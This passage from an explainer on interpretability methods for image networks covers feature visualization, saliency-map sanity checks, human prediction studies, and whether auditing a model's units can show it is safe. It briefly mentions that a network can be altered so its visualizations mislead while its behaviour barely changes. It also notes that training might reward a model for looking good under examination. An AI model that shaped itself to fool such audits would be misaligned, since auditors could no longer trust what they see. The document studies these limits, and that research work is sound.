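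The third family uses a learned prior, a model of what real images look like. One common approach is to train a generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers into a realistic image. The search then adjusts the list instead of the pixels, so it can reach only images that the generator can make. This gives the most photorealistic pictures, but Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert warned that it may be unclear what came from the network being studied and what came from the prior. A generator trained on photographs of whole dogs might produce a whole dog for a neuron that responds only to ears. It might also be unable to produce an unusual pattern that excites the neuron more.

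### Searching in different coordinates

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert made most of their own pictures by combining random changes with preconditioning, which changes the coordinates in which the search takes its steps without changing the objective.

Adding up waves of light and dark, from very broad to very fine, can produce any image. The Fourier transform converts pixel values into the strengths and positions of these waves. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, so broad waves are much stronger than fine ones. The researchers searched over the waves instead of the pixels, and rescaled them so that every frequency had equal energy. Red, green and blue values also tend to rise and fall together, so the researchers measured their correlations in the training set and used them to define three uncorrelated colour coordinates.

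The worked example shows what rescaling does. Replace h with a new coordinate v, where h = v/3. The gradient for v is 1, and raising v by 1 raises h by only a third. The first step now adds three times as much of the coarse pattern as of the fine one, where previously the ratio was the reverse. With a = b = 0.5, steps of size 0.01 and a blank image to start from, the search gives:

| Coordinates | Image after 100 steps (l, h) | Image after 5,000 steps (l, h) |
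|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.63, 1.90) | (1.00, 3.00) |
| Rescaled | (0.63, 0.32) | (1.00, 2.99) |

Both searches climb the same peak, but a researcher who stopped after 100 steps would get very different pictures.

A real network has many peaks, and a change of coordinates can also affect which one the search climbs. If it does, the pictures would stay different however long the search ran. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote that it was "hard to tell for sure" whether their preconditioning only made the search faster or also changed which peak it reached. The activation kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, so the search had not finished, which fits the first possibility. But preconditioning seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns even with every other constraint switched off, which they took as a sign of the second. This sign is weak because, as the worked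 example shows, an unfinished search can contain less fine detail even when there is only one peak.

The choice of coordinates affects the published pictures because they show where the search was when someone stopped it. The researchers thought the results looked much better and developed faster, but noted that a fair comparison is difficult because each method has its own settings.

### The settings behind one picture

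For the 2,560 steps behind most of the pictures in *Feature Visualization*, the researchers used Adam, a standard optimizer that adapts the size of each step, at a learning rate of 0.05. At each step they changed the image in this order:

1. They added a border of 16 pixels to avoid faults at the edges.
2. They shifted the image by up to 16 pixels.
3. They scaled it by a random factor of 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05.
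4. They rotated it by a random whole number of degrees from −5 to 5.
5. They shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.
6. They cropped the border.

To visualize a class, "Feature Visualization" (2017) maximized its logit rather than its probability, partly because the pictures looked better. The easiest way to raise a class's probability is often to make the other classes less likely, which reveals little about the class itself.

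Others have chosen quite different values. *Towards Distributed Neural Architectures* (2025) also searches over waves and uncorrelated colours. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) visualized parts of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 by optimizing the compressed image that the generator works with.

| Source | Steps | Optimizer and learning rate | Random changes |
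|---|---|---|---|
| *Feature Visualization* | 2,560 | Adam, 0.05 | Shifts, scaling, rotation |
| *Towards Distributed Neural Architectures* | 2,048 | Adam, 0.001 | Transformations, noise that fades over the run |
| Fel and colleagues | 256 | NAdam, 1.0 | Cropping, noise |
| Szokalski and Modrzejewski | 100 | Adam, 0.05 | Shifts, scaling, rotation |

The learning rates aren't directly comparable, because the searches use different coordinates. There is still no standard way to choose settings, and researchers tend to judge them by eye. Szokalski and Modrzejewski tuned one group of settings at a time on 30 channels and 30 latents of a sparse autoencoder, and kept a change when the pictures looked better. Total variation and smoothing helped with the channels, but the latents did worse with smoothing and better with a penalty that kept the average and spread of the compressed values normal.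 For one latent, stronger constraints turned a muddy texture into something like a cable, which matched the dataset examples.

Szokalski and Modrzejewski found the latents' pictures much clearer than the channels' and credited the autoencoder. But the constraints and starting images also differed, which makes it harder to attribute the difference in clarity to the autoencoder. The researchers made each starting image by running the generator with the relevant channel or latent amplified, using a strength setting of 50 for channels and 500 for latents. Without such a starting image, both kinds of search collapsed into noise.

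### Is the noise an error or a finding?

The main argument for regularization is that photographs rarely contain such noise, so a picture of it is little help in understanding how a network handles real images. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found adversarial examples interesting, but wrote that anyone who wants to understand how these models work in real life has to get past them.

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) argued against regularization in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*. Once a researcher builds in assumptions about what looks good, it is hard to tell how much of a picture comes from the network and how much from those assumptions. Regularization might also suppress features that the network uses. They added that it doesn't always make the pictures meaningful. Even the regularized pictures from 2017 showed no consistent concepts in the layer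 just before GoogLeNet's output.

They tried changing the network instead of the picture. In adversarial training, each training image first receives the small change that most increases the network's error, and the network then learns to classify the altered image correctly:

minimize over weights: average of [ max over small changes δ of loss(x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a training image and y is its correct label. Engstrom and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks this way and then ran activation maximization without regularization on the layer before the output. The pictures contained recognizable features such as stripes. Each neuron's picture showed the same concept whether the search started from noise or from a photograph, and that concept also appeared in the test images that activated the neuron most strongly. The same procedure produced mostly meaningless pictures for a normally trained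 ResNet-50.

Both networks use strided convolution and pooling, yet only the normally trained one needed regularization. Much of the noise therefore seems to reflect what ordinary training teaches a network to respond to, rather than the network's design. Engstrom and colleagues also found that they could alter one photograph almost invisibly until its activations in that layer nearly matched those of a very different photograph, a sensitivity that a picture without noise hides.

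Whether a regularized picture is faithful depends on which inputs matter. It may describe a neuron's behaviour on ordinary photographs well and still be a poor guide to its behaviour on images designed by an attacker. Adversarial training produces clearer pictures, but they describe the retrained network, so the problem remains for an existing model. Retraining also tends to reduce accuracy somewhat.

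### Fixing the strength of each wave

The 2017 method works less well on newer networks. Fel and colleagues found that its pictures for a vision transformer contained far more high-frequency energy than natural images, a problem they did not see with older networks such as VGG. They concluded that rescaling the image's frequencies was no longer enough and that adding more random changes didn't help.

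An alternative, MACO, fixes the strength of each wave in the image at its average over ImageNet photographs. The search can change only the phase, which determines where the light and dark parts of each wave fall. Experiments on human vision motivated this constraint because they suggest that people recognize objects mainly by phase. Fixing the strengths also halves the number of values to optimize and removes the need to choose a penalty weight.

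An experiment with 174 participants tested whether the pictures help people. Participants saw two copies of a photograph with different parts covered and had to say which copy would activate an output neuron more. Some had first seen MACO pictures for that neuron, some had seen pictures from the 2017 method, and a control group had seen none. The MACO group did significantly better than the 2017 group, which did not do significantly better than the control group. This is some of the best evidence that a new constraint made pictures more informative as well as more attractive, although it covers only output neurons.

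MACO can also hide what a neuron responds to. If a neuron responds to a very fine mesh, its ideal image might need more high-frequency energy than an average photograph has. Fel and colleagues acknowledged that an informative image may need to depart from the spectrum of natural images, and that realistic images do not necessarily explain a network well.

### Matching real activations

*VITAL* adjusts the generated image until its activations in several layers have roughly the same distribution as those of reference images, instead of maximizing the activation. The references are either photographs of a class or image patches that strongly excite a hidden neuron. For each channel, the method sorts both sets of activations and compares values of the same rank. If the generated image gives 0, 2 and 9 and the references give 1, 2 and 3, the 9 is compared with the 3 and counts as a large error.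 This discourages repeated patterns, which produce too many high activations. For hidden neurons, the method also weights each activation by its estimated relevance to the chosen neuron, so that grass behind a bird is less likely to appear in the visualization of a neuron that detects beaks.

The table shows how often two models correctly identified the class from its picture. One is the ResNet-50 that the pictures were meant to explain, and the other is CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text.

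| Images | ResNet-50 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 method | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| *VITAL* | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| Real photographs | – | 69.1% |

In a study with 58 people, participants also gave the new pictures higher ratings and described them more accurately.

The references can account for part of the large gain. Photographs of a class already contain the class, so a picture that matches them closely should be recognizable even if the network relies on only one detail of the object. A hidden neuron's picture is similarly limited by the patches, and is unlikely to show a response to something absent from them. The method is close to the dataset end of the 2017 spectrum.

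The low scores for MACO also show how much settings can matter. Fel and colleagues had reported that six other classifiers recognized between 82% and 97% of MACO's pictures for a related network, ResNetV2. The two evaluations used different networks and probably differed in details such as image size, so neither set of scores is a fixed property of the method.

### Generators as priors

Diffusion models, which turn noise into realistic images in many small steps, have made learned priors much more powerful. Zhou and colleagues used one to produce a varied set of images instead of a single peak. Their method, EnergyDPS, aims to sample images with the probability

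q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β · s(x))

Here p(x) is the diffusion model's estimate of how natural the image is, s(x) is the activation of the chosen feature, and β sets the weight given to the activation. At each diffusion step, the method nudges the image towards a higher activation.

Zhou and colleagues tested EnergyDPS on 100 features of the image model DINOv3, adjusting each method so that its pictures reached similar activations. Human raters judged how clearly each set of pictures showed a shared concept, on a scale from 1 to 4. EnergyDPS averaged 2.92, compared with 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer, which controls a diffusion model through text prompts. Zhou and colleagues argue that prompts fail to capture features that are hard to put into words.

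A clearer picture is not necessarily more faithful than another with the same activation. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues added a second goal, that the picture should match a fixed text description, and gradually made it stronger. The feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7 while the content of the pictures changed considerably. A high activation therefore can't show that everything in a picture comes from the feature. The raters judged clarity and did not have to predict what the network would do. Zhou and colleagues also caution that a prior based on natural images may miss evidence that the model uses but that doesn't look natural.

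*Structured Visual Landscape* (Zhao and Wang, 2026) introduces Vis-Lens, which goes further by avoiding a separate optimization for each image. The method trains an image generator whose internal codes are organized by the activations of network units or brain regions, then changes those codes directly to produce a preferred image. The images look natural, but the generator plays an even larger part in making them.

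Older constraints remain in use alongside these methods. *SALVE* (2025) visualizes the latents of a sparse autoencoder with total variation, a penalty on large pixel values and random transformations. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) credits better priors with improving the "intuitive appeal" of feature visualizations, but reports that networks still process these images very differently from natural ones.

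## When a picture misleads about the network

An auditor needs faithful pictures, ones that correctly show what the network computes on the inputs of interest. Nobody can judge faithfulness from the picture alone. A picture can be realistic (it resembles a photograph) and plausible (it seems to a viewer like a sensible account of the neuron) and still be wrong, because neither quality depends on what the network does. A high activation does depend on the network, but it shows only that the neuron responds to that particular image.

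A network can also classify a picture as intended when little in it is recognizable to anyone else. *VITAL* includes a comparison with DeepInversion, an earlier method that makes class pictures partly by matching statistics of a network's features. A ResNet-50 classified 100% of the DeepInversion pictures made from it as the intended class, but CLIP recognized the class in only 29.9%. For DenseNet121, another image classifier, the figures were 100% and 10.0%.

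In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue that researchers too often assume, without checking, that a method faithfully represents the model and that a single example faithfully represents what it is meant to illustrate. They warn that a vivid graphic can produce "a strong feeling of comprehension" whether or not it is faithful.

### A true cause that gives a false idea

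Suppose a neuron responds only to cats and cars, with activations reaching 10 for cats and 12 for cars. A dataset holds 20,000 photographs of cats and 1,000 of cars, and all of them excite the neuron to some degree. A search for the highest activation will produce a picture of a car, which correctly shows what excites the neuron most. But 20 out of every 21 photographs that excite it show cats, so someone who labelled the neuron a "car detector" and took each response as a sign of a car would be wrong about 95% of the time.

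A more realistic picture of a car would not show that most of the neuron's responses are to cats, and the strongest dataset examples might not either. If one car photograph in ten raises the neuron's activation above 10, the 100 strongest photographs in the dataset all show cars. A diversity term might produce a picture of a cat, but it would not show what share of the responses cats account for. To learn that, the researcher has to sample photographs from the whole range of activations.

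The same picture could represent the neuron accurately on other inputs. If the network received images only from a camera in a car park, nearly all the neuron's responses might come from cars.

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert warned that genuine examples can "still mislead us by only showing us one 'facet'" of what a feature represents. Optimization is especially prone to this because a plain run returns a single extreme case.

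The image that activates a neuron most strongly can look unlike everything that normally activates it. Leavitt and Morcos retell an example from Huszár (2017), in which a neuron responds to images of static whose pixels vary randomly around mid-grey, following a bell curve. Mid-grey is the most probable value for every pixel, so the most probable image is a plain grey square. Yet samples of static almost never come close to it, because some pixels always deviate. With 150,528 values and a standard deviation of 1, nearly all samples lie at a distance of about 388 (the square root of 150,528) from the grey square. If the neuron's activation rises with the probability of the image, optimization will produce the grey square, and a viewer would never guess that the neuron detects static.

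### Sanity checks for saliency maps

Researchers had the same problem with saliency maps, which colour a photograph according to how much each pixel contributed to the network's answer. They usually don't know what the correct map looks like, so they can't score a map directly. Instead, they can run a sanity check, in which they make a change that should affect the map in a known way. If the map responds in the wrong way, it can't be faithful.

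Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, made a change that should have no effect. They added a constant m to the input x and adjusted the bias b, a fixed number that each first-layer neuron adds to its weighted sum:

z = w · (x + m) + (b − w · m) = w · x + b

"The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods" (2017) describes a test of maps that show which pixels influenced a network's answer. The test used a small network that classified handwritten digits with 98.3% accuracy. The original network took pixel values from 0 to 1, and an altered copy took the same images with values shifted to between −1 and 0. A change to the copy's first-layer biases cancelled this shift, so every later activation and every answer stayed the same. A reliable method should therefore give identical maps for both networks.

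The plain gradient passed because the rate at which the output changes with a pixel doesn't depend on the constant. Guided Backprop, which works backwards through the network as the gradient does but discards negative values, also passed. A method that multiplies the gradient by the pixel value failed. If a white pixel and a black pixel both have a gradient of 2, they originally score 2 and 0. The shift changes their values from 1 and 0 to 0 and −1, so their scores become 0 and −2. The map now attributes everything to the background, although the network's output has not changed.

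For integrated gradients, the result depended on a choice by the researcher. This method compares the input x with a reference image x′ and adds up the gradients of the network's output F along the path between them:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Integrated gradients failed the uniform shift test when its reference was an image of zeros but passed with a black image, because black shifts with the input. When Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard pattern instead, it appeared in the maps with either reference. Layer-wise relevance propagation also failed the uniform shift test, since it in effect uses a reference of zeros.

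Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested saliency methods by making changes that should alter the maps. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random values, starting at the output and working down to the input. In another, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorized more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. In their medical example, a method that produces the same explanation after diagnoses are randomly assigned to CT scans explains nothing about how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

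The plain gradient and GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to make a coarse map, passed the test of randomizing the network's weights. The maps from Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM, which combines Guided Backprop with GradCAM, hardly changed even when all the weights were random. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines without using the network or its training data.

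| Method | Constant shift (map should stay the same) | Random weights (map should change) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Passes | Passes |
| Guided Backprop | Passes | Fails |
| Gradient times input | Fails | Mixed |
| Integrated gradients | Depends on the reference | Mixed |
| GradCAM | – | Passes |
| Guided GradCAM | – | Fails |

In the mixed cases, the outline of a bird remained visible after Adebayo and colleagues had randomized several blocks of layers, but the signs changed almost at once, so that pixels that had counted for the class now counted against it, and vice versa. Someone who looked only at the outline could mistake a map from a partly randomized network for a real explanation.

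### How defenders replied

An early dispute partly explains the mixed results. The workshop paper *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) reported that random and trained networks gave similar maps. In a note on that paper, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) traced the result for integrated gradients to two choices in the analysis. The comparison ignored the signs of the scores, and it included black pixels, which always score zero when the reference is a black image. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical digit image are black, so any two maps agree on most pixels.

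When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the rank correlation between the maps fell from nearly 1 to about 0.4. Multiplying by the pixel values, as the method does, would by itself produce a correlation of about 0.42 between maps with random gradients. When they kept the signs of the maps' values, the correlation fell to zero. They concluded only that the experiment had not shown the maps to be untrustworthy, and stressed that they had not shown the maps to be trustworthy. The later paper by Adebayo and colleagues reports results both with and without signs.

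Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images can make a sound method fail the check. An image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a correct map for a trained network may look like the map for a random one. They built tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, each image showed two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Both the plain gradient and Guided Backprop highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for an untrained one. Guided Backprop therefore passed, and they concluded that the check may be too weak to show which method is better.

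Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a more basic problem. A map of pure random noise gets an excellent score on the randomization test, because two samples of noise never resemble each other. Gradients in networks of this kind look much like noise, which may be partly why they pass. The constant-shift test has the opposite weakness, because a blank map would always pass it.

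They also pointed out that a faithful map should not change completely when only the upper layers are randomized. If the intact lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can, so the lake should stay unimportant in the map. In a ResNet-34, some connections skip layers, so randomizing one layer can leave the class scores largely unchanged. The map should then hardly change either.

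Binder and colleagues also compared the methods by replacing patches of each photograph with blurred copies and measuring how well the maps predicted the effect on the network's output. Guided Backprop and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did substantially better than plain gradients and integrated gradients, almost the reverse of the earlier ranking. The randomization test can expose a map that ignores the network, but passing it doesn't show that a map is faithful. Researchers still use the test for this limited purpose. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to the maps of a new image classifier, and they change considerably when the weights are random.

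### Can people predict what a neuron will do?

A good explanation of a neuron should help someone predict its response to a new image. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on channels of InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a channel and nine that activated it as little as possible, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. The example images were either photographs or synthetic images made with the 2017 method, and a control condition had no examples.

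The researchers made the choice as easy as they could by picking one of the two new photographs from those that activated the channel most and the other from those that activated it least. Ten people took part in the first experiment and 23 in the second.

| Example images | Synthetic | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strong and nine weak, first experiment | 82% | 92% |
| Nine strong and nine weak, second experiment | 72% | 91% |
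| One strong, second experiment | about 65% | 73% |

Participants who saw no examples did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. The synthetic images therefore helped, but photographs helped more. With photographs, participants were also more confident and answered about 3.7 seconds faster on average.

Neither lack of expertise nor an unlucky choice of channels explains the gap. People who knew convolutional networks did no better than people who didn't, and both groups did better with photographs. Borowski and colleagues also included channels hand-picked as easy to interpret, and accuracy on these was only slightly higher than on randomly chosen ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

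Photographs may have had an advantage because the test images were also photographs, chosen from the same extremes of channel activation. Borowski and colleagues replied that this is the right test because people mainly want to know how networks behave on natural inputs. But a participant can sometimes match two photographs by their general appearance without knowing which part of them excites the channel, and proponents of optimization had claimed that optimized images are better at showing that part.

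Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, therefore tested whether people could predict the effect of an intervention. They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a square of 90 by 90 pixels covered. In one copy the square was where it reduced the activation most, and in the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to pick the copy with the higher activation. The study involved 323 people recruited online, plus the two lead researchers as experts. Each online participant saw only one kind of example:

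| Examples shown | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Nine synthetic images | 67–68% |
| Photographs, or photographs mixed with synthetic images | 66–67% |
| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66–67% |

The synthetic images again helped, but no more than the alternatives did. Mixing them with photographs didn't help further, although *Zoom In* had described the two kinds of evidence as much stronger together. The two experts scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the other participants, so carelessness or confusion about the task can't explain the low scores.

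Simple rules that use no information about the channel came close to the same accuracy. Choosing the copy whose main object was less hidden gave 63% accuracy, as did choosing the copy whose square covered the less varied patch. Fel and colleagues adapted this task and found that one way of placing the square often put it on the background, which made the answer trivial. Anyone who uses such a task has to check how much participants could get right without understanding the neuron.

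Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledged that a square of fixed size can't always isolate the part that matters. Accuracy tended to rise when the two copies differed more in activation, and it was well above average for some channels. The result is strong evidence against the claim that optimized images help people understand causes better than photographs do. It does not show that optimized images are useless, since both studies found that people did better with them than with no examples.

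### Do networks process the pictures like photographs?

Poor predictions don't prove that a picture is misleading, because people might misread a faithful one. Geirhos and colleagues therefore used a test without human viewers. They reasoned that if a picture explains how a network recognizes cats, it should activate much the same channels as photographs of cats do, at least in the middle and later layers.

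They made pictures for the output classes of InceptionV1 with the 2017 method. For each layer, they measured how similar the activations were for three kinds of pair, using rank correlation. The calculation amounts to:

score = (s_picture − s_different) / (s_same − s_different)

Here s_picture is the similarity between a class's picture and photographs of the class, s_same is the similarity between photographs of the same class, and s_different is the similarity between photographs of different classes. If these were 0.32, 0.50 and 0.30, the score would be 0.02 / 0.20 = 0.1. A score of 1 means the picture resembles photographs of its class as closely as they resemble each other, and a score of 0 means it resembles them no more than photographs of other classes do.

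In roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, the scores were close to 0. Judged by its activations, a picture of a cat resembled photographs of cats about as much as a photograph of a pizza did. The scores rose in the last third, but Geirhos and colleagues cautioned that similar activations in late layers can arise in different ways. They concluded that the pictures don't explain how the network processes natural images.

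Part of the gap may be harmless. Photographs of aeroplanes often share a blue sky as well as wings, and the sky makes them more similar. A picture that showed only what causes the response would score lower for leaving out the sky, even though its makers regard that omission as a virtue. Geirhos and colleagues accepted that a picture may differ from photographs in its low-level features. But the scores were also near 0 in middle layers that supposedly detect parts of objects, and missing backgrounds seem unlikely to fully explain those scores.

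*VITAL* provides related evidence from the layer just before the output of a ResNet-50. It plots the activations for five breeds of dog in two dimensions, where the photographs form five separate clusters. Pictures from methods that search over waves, as the 2017 method does, fall together at a single point far from all five. Pictures from VITAL's own method fall near the centres of the correct clusters, which is partly what the method aims for, since it matches the distributions of activations in real images.

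Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone who can alter a network can change its feature visualizations almost at will while barely changing its behaviour on photographs.

### What the extremes of a function can reveal

Geirhos and colleagues proved that feature visualization can't guarantee a faithful account of a neuron, even with perfect optimization. They treat a neuron as a function f that assigns an activation to every possible image. The user receives the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with both values, and then has to predict f(x) for a new image x.

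A user who always guesses the midpoint between the two values will never be wrong by more than half the range. The theorem shows that for many kinds of function, no method of reading the pictures guarantees a smaller error. For any neuron, there is another with the same two extreme images and values that behaves so differently on other images that no single prediction can be close for both.

The cat and car neuron helps illustrate why. A second neuron might have the same lowest point and the same activation of 12 for the car, but stay at 0 for every cat. Both neurons would then have the same two pictures. A user who predicted 5 for a cat would be off by 5 for either neuron, and any other guess would be further off for one of them.

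| What the user knows about the function | Can the user predict f(x), exactly or approximately? | Can the user tell whether f(x) is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or only that it is a neural network | No | No |
| It is monotonic, convex, or made of flat pieces | No | No |
| It changes no faster than a known rate | No | Only if the rate is low |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No | No |
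| It is a straight line in one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

"Yes" and "no" here refer to guarantees. The result for weighted sums is surprising, because such functions are so simple. Take two pixels that each range from 0 to 1, and compare these functions:

f(x₁, x₂) = 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂
g(x₁, x₂) = 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂

The functions f and g both reach their maximum of 1 when the two pixels are white and their minimum of 0 when both are black. But when only the first pixel is white, f is 0.9 and g is 0.1, so the all-white and all-black images don't show which pixel matters more to each function.

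This result also depends on which images the search may use. If the search fixed the overall magnitude of the image, as was done in 2009, the best image would be a picture of the weights. That picture, together with the highest and lowest values, would determine the function completely. This helps little with neurons in deeper layers, because they are not simple weighted sums.

The theorems concern the worst case over all possible images, including ones no camera would produce. A trained neuron may be far more predictable than the functions in the proofs, and the prediction studies suggest that pictures carry some information about typical cases. Researchers also use more than two pictures per neuron, along with dataset examples. The theorems still show that trusting a picture requires further knowledge about the network, such as how it responds between the extremes.

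### Pictures as a source of hypotheses

Geirhos and colleagues recommended feature visualization for exploring a network but not for confirming a claim about one, and advised researchers to combine it with other methods, such as dataset examples. Leavitt and Morcos similarly wrote that researchers can get an intuition from a method, form a hypothesis from it, and test that hypothesis by other means.

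Pasting a baseball beside a grey whale was a test of this kind, because the visualization only suggested the idea and the network's output could have refuted it. On this view, a misleading visualization wastes time but does limited damage, provided that someone runs the test and the test can detect the error.

Recent work still relies on viewers' impressions in places. *Probing the Probes* (2025) examines concept activation vectors, which are directions that a researcher derives from examples of a concept such as "boat" or "horse". It visualizes them with the 2017 method and describes the images as hard to interpret but containing exaggerated features closely related to the concepts. That judgement rests on how plausible the images looked to people who already knew which concept to look for.

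The study of 58 people in *VITAL* partly avoids this problem. Participants rated how well pictures matched a class name, rated how well a hidden neuron's pictures matched image patches that excite it, and described pictures in their own words. The authors acknowledge that the first task gives the answer away. The second gives their method an advantage because the method uses such patches as references. The third is more convincing because participants had no hint. The median similarity between their descriptions and the correct class was more than 0.2 higher for the new method's pictures than for those of the other methods. A separate forced-choice study also favoured the new pictures.

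For *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025), researchers trained a model to predict human brain activity from the activations of an image network. They optimized images to raise the predicted response of chosen visual areas, then showed some of the images to people in a scanner. The images reliably activated the intended areas. This is good evidence that optimization can find real causes, since the effect carried over from the model to the brain.

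An image optimized to activate a brain region strongly may not be typical of what the region responds to. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026), researchers used a model of brain activity to optimize an image for a simulated region that responds to faces. The image activated the simulated region about four times as strongly as a photograph of a face did. The researchers did not conclude that the model represents the image as a face in any everyday sense. The search had found an image that matches what the region responds to more closely than photographs can.

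*Letting the neural code speak* (2026) describes a way to test a verbal description of what seems to excite or suppress a neuron in a monkey's visual system. The researchers generate new images from the description and use a model of the neuron to predict its responses to them. They then rank these predictions among the predicted responses to 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. If the description is right, images of something that excites the neuron should rank near the top, and images of something that suppresses it near the bottom. As a control, the researchers put randomly chosen photographs through the same rotations and shifts as the generated images.

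A description can pass this test and still be incomplete. For the neuron that responds to cats and cars, generated images of cars would rank near the top, so the description "cars" would pass even though it omits cats. To find the cats, a researcher would also have to check whether the description covers photographs that excite the neuron less strongly.

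## Whether understanding a model can show that it is safe

An auditor who concludes from a set of pictures that a model is safe relies on five premises:

1. The units the auditor examines have stable meanings.
2. The pictures report those meanings faithfully.
3. The examination covers everything that matters.
4. People can take in the result.
5. Nothing in training rewards the model for looking good under examination.

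If all five hold, the examination can show that the model is safe, meaning that it has no dangerous faults. If some fail, the examination may still support a weaker conclusion. One such conclusion is that the method reliably detects faults of a certain kind, which means it finds them with a known, high probability. An auditor might also claim only to have discovered some faults, or to understand the model better than before.

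Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues discussed most of these premises in 2018, in a section of *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* headed "How Trustworthy Are These Interfaces?"

### Semantic dictionaries and stable meanings

The interfaces in that article depend on a "semantic dictionary", which lists the neurons that responded at a given position in a photograph, strongest first, and shows each neuron's feature visualization beside its activation. For a Labrador's head, the reader sees pictures resembling a floppy ear, a snout and fur instead of only a list of numbers.

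The researchers chose pictures over words because words lose detail. GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to differ in how long or droopy the ear is and in what surrounds it. Labeling them all "floppy ear" would hide those differences. Other patterns are familiar but have no common name, such as the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water.

A dictionary of this kind uses one picture of each neuron to explain every photograph, so it works only if the neuron means the same thing in all of them. If the entry for unit 55 of mixed4e showed a cat, the explanation of a photograph of a car that activated the unit would also include a cat.

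Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues listed this as the first of two concerns about trust. They conceded that many neurons, including the polysemantic ones, lacked such a clean meaning, and that adversarial examples can fool a model's features just as they can fool the model. But they argued that features "do not need to be flawless detectors" for it to be useful to treat them as detectors, and that it can be interesting to identify when a detector misfires.

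This reply works for someone looking for faults. For example, the discovery that a baseball could make a network mistake a whale for a shark was the discovery of a misfire. The reply doesn't work for someone trying to prove safety, because a label describes what a detector usually does, and the exceptions may be dangerous. Autoencoder latents have exceptions too, such as the latent for words beginning with S that did not activate on "short".

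The meanings of a model's components can also drift during training. *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, lists how this happens as an open problem. A dictionary of these meanings made before a round of training may therefore be partly out of date afterwards, so an auditor has to check it again.

### Faithful pictures and attributions

A feature visualization can omit some of what the feature responds to, or include content that comes from the regularization, so the usual advice is to treat it as a hypothesis and test it. That works well for one claim about one feature, but an auditor relying on thousands of visualizations would need thousands of tests.

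Even a faithful picture of a neuron can lead people to false beliefs about the rest of the network. Leavitt and Morcos list three assumptions people may make from such pictures: that the picture is representative of the neuron's behaviour, that the neuron handles a clearly bounded part of the task, and that the neuron is typical of the network. Their example is a neuron in a language model that appeared to track whether a text was positive or negative. When other researchers removed it, the network still detected sentiment almost as well. An auditor could therefore label that neuron correctly and still wrongly conclude that the network depended on it.

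The second concern in the 2018 paper's section on trust was attribution, which the interfaces used to connect features to the network's output. The researchers acknowledged recent evidence that many attribution methods were unreliable. They also asked whether the idea of attribution itself might be flawed, because an output can depend on interactions between inputs.

If an output is the product of two features, a · b, and the features rise from 0 to 1 one after the other, the output stays at 0 until the second feature rises. That feature then seems responsible for the whole change, so the attribution depends on the order in which the features rise. The researchers called this path-dependence. They suggested that an interface could show users how much an attribution depends on the path, but a deeper worry was that path-dependence might dominate the result.

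They considered attribution between adjacent layers reliable because the mapping there is simple and essentially linear. If a neuron's total is 2a + 3b, the inputs contribute 2a and 3b whichever is added first. For layers further apart, they relied on experience, in which attribution from high-level features to the output had been much more consistent than attribution to the input. They did not believe that path-dependence dominated.

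The defence of attribution between adjacent layers holds for the weighted sum but not entirely for the neuron, which replaces a negative total with zero. If a neuron computes max(0, a + b − 1), and a and b rise from 0 to 1 one after the other, whichever rises second gets all the credit, as with the product. Even a correct attribution doesn't settle what a neuron's activity means. If a neuron responds to both cats and cars, its exact contribution to the next layer doesn't reveal whether that contribution represents a cat or a car.

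The researchers also changed how they calculated their maps of image positions. To reduce the noise from max pooling, they shared the gradient among the inputs in each window in proportion to their activations. They also cancelled out the checkerboard patterns. These changes made the maps easier to read, but as with regularization, part of the clarity came from the researchers' choices.

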